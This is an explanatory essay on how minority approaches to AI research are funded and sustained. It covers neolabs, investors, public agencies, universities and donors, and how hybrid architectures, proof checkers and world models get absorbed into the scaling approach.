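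In a spiking network, as in the brain, a unit responds only when its inputs change. This saves energy, but spiking networks never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard chips. Researchers also benefit from using the same methods as each other. Those who study images can now easily follow papers on language, and a researcher who chooses an unusual method loses some of that benefit.

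### What a supporter can provide

A minority approach needs money, suitable computers, time, and people who will carry it on. It may also need a protected niche, where customers have a reason to choose it before it can compete. Supporters differ in which of these they are good at providing.

| Supporter | Main contribution | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Large sums, quickly | A failed funding round or a sale |
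| Chipmakers and cloud companies | Computing power | A change in their own plans |
| Public agencies | Money for a fixed term, and sometimes a first customer | The end of a programme or a change of government |
| Universities | Time and trained successors | Retirements and departures |
| Donors | Money that needn't earn a return | A change of mind or a lost fortune |

### Start-ups without a product

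Investors have recently become the richest of these supporters by funding neolabs, start-ups that mainly do long-term AI research and usually have no product. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the Indian business newspaper Mint carried in January 2026, universities and company laboratories used to do the most ambitious research, while start-ups looked for ways to make money from it.

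Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded in two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had anything for sale. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, mentions a broader count of more than 40 neolabs with over $40 billion.

Both totals overstate the money for alternatives, because many neolabs accept scaling. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model. Thinking Machines Lab, which a former OpenAI executive, Mira Murati, helped to found, sells a service for customising models. In December 2026 Discovery Loop, a company founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and others, raised $1.2 billion to speed up science with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. None of these aims requires a different way of building AI.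 Four neolabs that do reject part of the scaling approach have raised about $3.4 billion:

| Neolab | What it wants to change | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Predict how the world will change, instead of predicting text | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learn from trial and error, without human data | $1.1 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learn from far less data | $1.18 billion |
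| Adaption Labs | Keep learning while in use | $50 million |

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, asked for €500 million and raised €890 million, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it couldn't "release a product in three months" as an ordinary start-up might. The company began with about a dozen employees in four cities, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*.

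Early results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May offered proofs supporting what JEPA is trained to learn, but found that current models are brittle. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that the company has started work in manufacturing and biomedicine but has not said which will come first.

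Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on DeepMind's Go programs. He wants agents to teach themselves in simulated environments instead of learning from human data, which he calls "a kind of fossil fuel" (City AM, *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). By September 2026 the company had hired six senior people, four of them from Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

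AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for learning without human examples, but Go has fixed rules that a computer can reproduce exactly. Sutton, who shares Silver's preference for learning from experience, doubts that simulations are enough. He co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after it starts work. To build such an agent, they must prevent networks from losing old skills while learning new ones, a problem Sutton considers "totally curable".

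Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy. They want a user's correction to change a model's behaviour immediately, and they are looking for ways to train networks without the usual small adjustments to every weight. Hooker told Observer that a traditional frontier laboratory couldn't do this because it splits the work among separate teams. In February 2026, she also predicted that no such laboratory would quadruple the size of its model in the next year. She may be right, but OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster around then, so Adaption Labs can't assume that scaling has reached its limit.

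### How neolabs change course

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, is the largest neolab by funding, but it might not be an alternative to scaling. It had raised $3 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026 (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). The company has published no research since it started in 2024, so outsiders can't tell which parts of scaling it rejects. In Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*, Sutskever says "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia expects the deal to increase the company's computing power tenfold. If the research succeeds, the result will probably be a new form of scaling.

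Flapping Airplanes seems to have broadened its aims. When it raised its first $180 million in January, its founders estimated that current models need 100,000 to a million times more data than people do to learn. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* says they were considering a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights. By October, when investors put in another $1 billion, the company was also promoting software that lets one chip do several jobs at once instead of sitting idle between jobs. Co-founder Asher Spector said that making every chip 10% more productive would be worth a great deal.

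The software would be worth most to the companies that own the most chips. A company that spends $100 billion a year on computing could do the same work for about $9 billion less. Selling it to them might pay for Flapping Airplanes' more unusual research, but it might also become the company's whole business.

World Labs (2026) announced in September that the chipmaker AMD would acquire it. AMD is paying $8.2 billion in shares, according to ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026). The sale should close by the end of the year. Li said the company needed to get closer to the hardware. The deal could help world models if AMD designs chips for them, but AMD will decide how long the work continues.

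Staff can also leave for larger companies, which have offered some researchers more than $300 million, according to Mint. Meta hired one of Thinking Machines' founders, and OpenAI hired two more in January 2026. Safe Superintelligence lost its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025. Investors have begun to ask founders whether they will stay for ten years.

Secrecy makes these losses worse. Only slightly more than half of the neolabs in The Economist's count had published any code, and often that code was just for a demonstration. On Zollman's account, secrecy has one benefit, because researchers who can't see each other's early failures are less likely to give up together. But if a secretive company closes, its approach may leave no public record, and the next people to try it will repeat the same mistakes.

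### The suppliers behind the investors

Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, Ineffable, Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes. Google has invested in Ineffable and will also supply it with Nvidia chips through its cloud service (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). For both companies, a neolab is a customer and a cheap hedge against a new method overtaking scaling. Nvidia would probably still sell the chips if that happened.

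This helps only alternatives that run well on ordinary GPUs. A few investors also fund unusual hardware. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Steve Jang's firm, Kindred Ventures, has invested in Extropic, which is building chips suited to world models, and that Jang expects many kinds of model to last.

All this money is small next to what the leading companies spend. Anthropic has promised its suppliers roughly $70 billion over the next 12 months. The $23 billion that investors gave 29 neolabs in two years would cover about four months of that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of about $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of it was for AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. At that rate, they spend $23 billion in about ten days, and the $3.4 billion for the four neolabs in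 the table in a day and a half.

The comparison doesn't prove that alternatives have too little money. In Kitcher's example the minority approach should get three teams in ten, but a team with an untested idea needs far less computing power than one training a leading model. The gap will matter if one of the four has to show that its method works at full scale.

### Public agencies

Governments can pay for research that may never earn a profit, though seldom for long. DARPA's programmes usually run for three to five years, and its managers stay for about as long. In 2017 DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme on networks that keep learning after training, almost a decade before Adaption Labs raised money for a similar purpose. In 2022 it started another, on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. DARPA can also lead researchers to a customer, since the armed forces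 may pay extra for a system whose behaviour they can verify. But when a programme ends without a buyer, its teams have to find other funding or change subject.

Britain's ARIA has more legal protection than most agencies, because the law that created it stops ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. Besides Safeguarded AI, it has a £42 million programme to develop chips that calculate in unusual ways, with the aim of cutting the hardware cost of AI to a thousandth. This directly addresses the hardware lottery. But a secure agency can still drop an approach, as ARIA did with its original plan for gatekeepers.

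SPRIND, which Germany founded in 2019 to support breakthrough inventions, runs many of its programmes as contests with several rounds. For example, it might give ten teams €1 million each, then choose the best three and give them €5 million each. Such a contest would cost €25 million and deliberately support ten ideas at first, though the agency would later drop seven. But judges have to compare the teams after the first round, when a better method that takes longer to develop may look worst. Longer first rounds would reduce that risk, but the agency could then afford fewer teams.

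Several governments also offer researchers time on public computers. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, the whole machine would take almost a year and a half to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and the largest runs of 2025 were probably several times that size. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which Isambard-AI could do in less than two days. A team that got enough time on the machine could therefore test a new kind of network at a scale that only a few companies could reach six years ago.

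That would help an approach like the redesigned LSTM, which had promising results in smaller models, but not spiking networks or other methods that GPUs run badly. Public computers also have many other users, such as climate scientists and drug researchers, and a committee that distributes time by past results will tend to favor established methods.

### Universities and donors

Universities can no longer match companies in computing power or pay, but they can still employ a researcher for thirty years. They also train new researchers, and a field can survive even if most of them leave for industry. A professor who trains one PhD graduate every two years for thirty years trains 15 in all, and only one of them has to become a professor of the same subject to keep the field the same size. If 70% join companies, four or five remain. Getting one of those hired is the harder problem, because departments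 tend to hire in fashionable subjects.

Neolabs could cut off the supply of academic researchers earlier by attracting students before they finish a doctorate. Flapping Airplanes deliberately recruits people who would otherwise have started one, and its 11 employees in January 2026 included an 18-year-old still in high school. Louis Castricato left a doctorate at Brown University to start Overworld, which builds world models for video games, after deciding that there was little fundamental research left to do on LLMs. His move added a researcher to the field of world models but removed someone who might have trained others at Brown.

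Stefano Ermon, a professor at Stanford, told the Wall Street Journal that turnover in universities was the highest in his ten years of teaching and that training the next generation might become harder. Ermon has also raised $50 million for Inception, a neolab that develops diffusion models. These models make a rough version of a whole passage and then refine it, instead of writing one token after another.

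The same money could keep an academic group going indefinitely. A university that invested $50 million could spend 4%, or $2 million, a year, enough for about 20 doctoral students at $100,000 each. At that rate, Flapping Airplanes' first $180 million would provide $7.2 million a year, about 14 times the reported budget of the Canadian programme that supported neural networks. These groups couldn't train a large model, but they would publish their work and keep producing people who understood it. Investors won't fund this because they would own nothing at the end.

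Donors might support alternative approaches, and some already fund work on safer AI, including LawZero's. They can move faster than governments and don't need a profit, but a large donor's money can also disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to projects on AI safety and other long-term problems by September 2022. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned.

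New donors may soon come from the leading AI companies. CBS News reports that Anthropic's share sale made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires. Some of them may want to pay for safer alternatives. But their wealth would be mostly shares in a company that depends on scaling, so they would have less to give if scaling did badly, which is when alternatives would have their best chance.

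### How long investors can wait

An investor can believe that a neolab will probably fail and still buy its shares. Suppose investors want a return of 20% a year and think that Ineffable, which they valued at $5.1 billion in April 2026, will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing. This is how likely the good outcome has to be, leaving aside any new shares the company sells in the meantime:

| Years until the outcome | Average value investors need | Chance of $1 trillion they need |
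|---|---|---|
| 10 | $32 billion | 3% |
| 20 | $196 billion | 20% |
| 30 | $1,211 billion | More than 100% |

With a ten-year wait, the investors could consider the price fair even if they expected to lose everything 97% of the time. They would be like Kitcher's ambitious scientist, who leaves a crowded approach for a small chance of a large reward. With a thirty-year wait, even certain success wouldn't justify the price. Neural networks took 26 years to go from the 1986 back-propagation paper to AlexNet, and a wait that long would require about a 58% chance of success.

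Investors don't have to hold their shares until the end. The value of Flapping Airplanes rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months, so its first backers could already make a large profit if they found a buyer. An approach could in principle last for decades this way, with each group of investors selling to the next. But every new group needs a reason to expect that another will follow. Good results would be one reason. General excitement about AI might be another, though it weakened when share prices fell in November 2026. Discovery Loop's funding shows that famous founders could still raise money afterwards, but investors may learn little from Dean's reputation about the prospects of less famous people with stranger ideas.

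The best-funded neolabs are in no immediate danger of running out of cash. Flapping Airplanes has about two dozen employees. If each costs $2 million a year, its $1.18 billion would cover them for more than 20 years, longer than most research grants last. Three training runs at $300 million each would reduce that to about six years. The founders could spend slowly, but investors who have just bought in at a $6 billion valuation will probably want to see the large runs.

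## When the dominant approach absorbs its rivals

Even an approach that no investor will support can stay in use if the leading companies build its best ideas into their own systems. This is absorption, in which a rival's technique becomes a component of the dominant approach. It differs from coexistence, in which both approaches remain separate choices with their own developers, as the ring and the mule did in cotton spinning. It also differs from defeat, in which people stop using the technique.

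Hybrid cars show why a rival's supporters may have mixed feelings about absorption. In 1997 Toyota began selling the Prius, which added an electric motor and a larger battery to a petrol car. It used less fuel, but it still produced exhaust and needed filling stations. This partly satisfied drivers who liked electric cars because they were cheap to run, but not those who wanted no exhaust. When an AI technique is absorbed, it also matters whether it keeps the quality that attracted people and whether anyone still develops it for its own sake.

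### State-space layers inside transformers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, a transformer's attention layer stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and blends the values whose keys match best. The layer can retrieve an exact detail from thousands of words earlier, but the memory it needs grows with every token.

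A state-space layer's fixed-size summary is a table of numbers that the layer updates after each token. The best-known design is Mamba, from 2023. It and several newer relatives are recurrent layers, which read a text in order. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains how one of these relatives, Gated DeltaNet, corrects its table instead of only adding to it. Suppose the code of a safe in a story is 40 and later changes to 50. Simple addition would leave 90 in the table. Gated DeltaNet looks up the code, finds 40, and adds only the missing 10.

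Replacing attention layers can save a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that at about 32,000 tokens, a common type of attention layer needs 128 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1. Replacing three of four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers therefore cuts memory use from 512 megabytes to about 131. The remaining attention layer uses nearly all of that, so the proportion of attention layers limits how much memory a hybrid can save.

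The Israeli company AI21 built the first large commercial hybrid, with seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hybrid needed 4 gigabytes of memory to keep track of 256,000 tokens, while Mixtral, a transformer that used about as many parameters per token, needed 32.

The hybrid included some attention layers because Mamba alone often failed to follow the format of examples. In one test, small models saw a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and then had to label another. The transformer scored 84.1%, Mamba 48.8% and the hybrid 90.9%. Mamba often gave sensible answers such as "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of using one of the two labels. Making one layer in eight an attention layer was enough to fix this.

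Other developers chose different proportions. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann) describes nine Mamba-2 layers for each transformer block. The last column below gives the most memory each mix could save on a very long text, compared with using the same attention layer throughout.

| Model | Released | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | March 2024 | 7 | 8-fold |
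| Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | 9 | 10-fold |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | 3 | 4-fold |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3 | 4-fold |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 3 | 4-fold |

Hybrids have spread quickly. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 model releases by design. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, but 17 of the 27 from 2026 were. Some of the models counted as hybrids only mix different kinds of attention, so the count overstates the success of state-space ideas. Of 11 leading open models in September 2026, five had recurrent layers, and all 11 could still look up individual tokens. Absorption can also be temporary. The Chinese company MiniMax used recurrent layers in an early model, then went back to attention throughout.

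### What the merger kept

Hybrids keep some of the memory savings of recurrent models. IBM says its hybrids need over 70% less memory than ordinary transformers when they handle long documents for many users at once, so customers can run them on cheaper chips. But a hybrid's memory use still grows with the length of the text, while a purely recurrent model's stays constant. At a million tokens, the four-layer hybrid in Merrill and colleagues' example would need about 4,100 megabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for four recurrent layers.

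A company can also use the savings to build a bigger model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Granite comes closer than K3 to fulfilling the hope that state-space models would free AI from huge computers. Neither model is easier to understand than an ordinary transformer.

Merging the two approaches also created new abilities. A transformer has trouble tracking something through a long series of changes, such as a ball hidden under one of three cups that are swapped a hundred times. Recurrent layers can do this but are bad at recalling exact details. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

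Absorption has been good for Mamba's inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu. They had suggested combining Mamba with attention, and IBM worked with them on the forerunner of Granite 4.0. But absorption can change which improvements are worth making. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that Mamba-2 beat the original Mamba on its own but did worse when combined with attention, so AI21 kept the original. Based on that experiment, a researcher trying to replace attention would choose Mamba-2, while one designing a component to use alongside attention would choose the original.

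### Proof checkers beside language models

A proof checker is a symbolic program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the proof checker most widely used with language models. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and offer *m* + *n* as half of their sum. Lean confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). If the person offered *m* + *n* + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof.

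A language model can write a proof that looks right but has a gap. If it writes the proof in Lean, Lean's checker finds the gap and returns an error message, and the model tries again. Developers can also reward a model during training for each proof that Lean accepts. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the competition problems into Lean by hand.

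In summer 2026 OpenAI solved ten problems whose main results mathematicians and computer scientists had not advanced for at least a decade, and published Lean versions of the proofs. It spent less than $2,000 on each, according to Willison (2026), who notes that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had tried 200 in total at that price, each solution would have cost up to $40,000, which is still cheap.

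Lean still guarantees that the proofs it accepts are valid when it is combined with a neural network, because its checker runs outside the network and determines whether each proof is accepted. A recurrent layer is not independent in this way, because the other layers in the network go on to change its output.

The guarantee is narrow, though, because Lean can express few questions outside mathematics and software. A model whose proofs all pass can still give bad medical advice. Lean also doesn't show how the model found a proof, and a proof thousands of lines long may be hard for a person to follow. Lean therefore gives supporters of symbolic AI certainty on some questions, but it does much less for those who wanted to understand the system's reasoning.

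Lean is a component of the dominant approach, but it has kept more independence than state-space models have. Mathematicians were using it and building a shared library of theorems before language models could help much, and they could carry on if AI companies lost interest.

### Which world model the laboratories took up

World models are a less complete case of absorption. LeCun's version predicts only a compressed form of what comes next, while a generative world model predicts the images themselves. Transformer reports that in early 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". That August it showed Genie 3, which produces a scene a user can move around in, at 24 frames a second.

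The generative kind fits more easily into the scaling approach because it has a simple target (the next image) and developers can keep training larger networks on more video. It also makes convincing practice environments for robots and other agents. People can watch its predictions and notice when something impossible happens, which they can't do with compressed predictions.

But the generative kind gives up the efficiency LeCun wanted. One frame at Genie 3's resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million colour values, or 66 million a second. To predict whether a cup will fall off a table, a system needs the cup's position and motion, not the pattern on the wallpaper. A compressed model might need only a few thousand numbers.

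Meta gave LeCun's version a try, and a robot using the company's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command without having seen them before, according to Transformer. LeCun continues the work at AMI Labs. The two versions now coexist, and success for the generative kind would be little evidence of whether LeCun is right.

### What would happen if scaling stalled

These mergers happened while scaling was still bringing improvements. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that laboratories would also adopt a new paradigm quickly if scaling stopped working. He thinks they won't risk one before then, but that after "a few months of confusion" they would try the proposals they already had, and progress would resume where it had stopped.

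Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate how soon someone might discover a paradigm as important as the transformer. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last big discovery came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gave a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

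The result depends heavily on the starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes models that reason before answering, which date from 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a 50% chance of a discovery within two years, though perhaps a smaller one.

For alternatives to scaling, Alexander's claim about a quick switch matters more than the date of the discovery. It has three premises:

- Candidates for a new paradigm are ready.
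- The laboratories notice them.
- Existing computers suit them.

Plenty of alternative designs exist, but many have faults that appear only at large scale. AI21 had no trouble training hybrid models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When it trained the full-sized Jamba, the loss repeatedly jumped, until Lieber and colleagues found that some values inside the Mamba layers were growing too large. The Qwen team tried removing the part of its attention layers that tracks word order. This made little difference in pre-training, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. If a new design had four such faults and each took a three-month run to find, the switch would take a year.

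Laboratories do notice promising work. AI21 released Jamba less than four months after Mamba's inventors published their paper. Yet Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still hadn't agreed whether hybrids were worth the cost and risk of switching. OpenAI says that deep learning has a long history of people missing simple insights for years. If scaling stalled, laboratories would search harder, so these delays may overstate how long they would then take to find and adopt an alternative.

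Recurrent layers run well on existing chips, but they still needed new software. The Qwen team wrote its own programs, which made the layers' training calculations about two to three times as fast. IBM worked on this with the makers of several widely used programs for running models, and released an ordinary transformer for customers whose software couldn't run hybrids. Capsule networks and spiking networks would need much bigger changes.

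OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test of Alexander's argument. Progress in pre-training slowed after GPT-4, and the company released its first model trained to reason 18 months after GPT-4 came out. This supports the view that another method can take over when progress with one slows. But the new method used the same networks and chips, so it was about as easy to adopt as a new method could be.

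Alexander's argument is therefore convincing for approaches similar to today's systems and much weaker for others. A laboratory in a hurry would probably choose whatever suited its chips, software and staff. Even if Alexander is right that AI would keep advancing after scaling stalled, the stall might not help supporters of readable or provably safe designs.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that do research could make unusual ideas much easier to test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has seen the company's models solve one open problem in mathematics after another, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

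Some of those mathematical problems may have stayed open mainly because nobody had asked a model to solve them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observation that two models already on the market could prove one of the results in an ordinary chat. Models might make progress on neglected ideas about AI in the same way. But Lean can check a proof easily, while a new kind of network must be trained before anyone knows whether it works, and Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments.

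Suppose a small test of a new idea takes $100,000 of researchers' time and $50,000 of computing. If AI agents do the researchers' work for $2,000, the cost falls from $150,000 to $52,000, and a university could test almost three times as many ideas. A full-scale test that needs $30 million of computing would cost almost as much as before. Automation would therefore help most with early tests of unusual ideas, which are often hard to fund, and least with the large tests that would convince a leading company.

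Some direct evidence suggests that AI can reduce the disadvantage of unusual designs. Kimi reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a chip. K3's recurrent layers needed new kernels, as would many rival designs. In a separate experiment, K3 designed a chip for a tiny model of its own kind in 48 hours. The chip, designed for a manufacturing process from around 2008, worked in simulation. Making a competitive chip would still take a factory and a lot of money, but design is one of the costs that keep people from building hardware for untested methods.

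AI could instead make the current approach so productive that nobody wants to leave it. Mabrok (2026) makes this argument about science in general in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. According to Mabrok, scientists mostly use AI to work faster within theories they already have, so they would lose more by abandoning them. AI systems also learn from papers written within the dominant theories, which could make it hard for them to suggest alternatives.

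Mabrok thinks AI could still help scientists escape the dominant approach. An AI system's training data includes abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and the system has no career to protect or favourite method to defend. It could also match forgotten techniques to current problems far faster than a person could. This is plausible, but Mabrok offers no data on how often AI does this. An AI system doing research also works on whatever its owner chooses. If a company rewards it for lowering the loss of the next transformer, the company's priorities will restrict its search even if it has none of its own.

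Automating research may also take away one of the few advantages that minority approaches have had. Neural networks survived years of little support because a few stubborn people kept working on them with modest computers. If AI agents come to do most research, a company with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many of them.

The evidence so far fits both possibilities. K3 made an unusual kind of layer cheaper to run, but for one of the largest language models in the world. OpenAI says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, though it credits automation with only a small part of its progress in 2026. Neither company reports that AI has revived an abandoned approach. OpenAI has published how fast its models' loss is falling, but not how its automated research is divided between improving the present design and looking for a different one.
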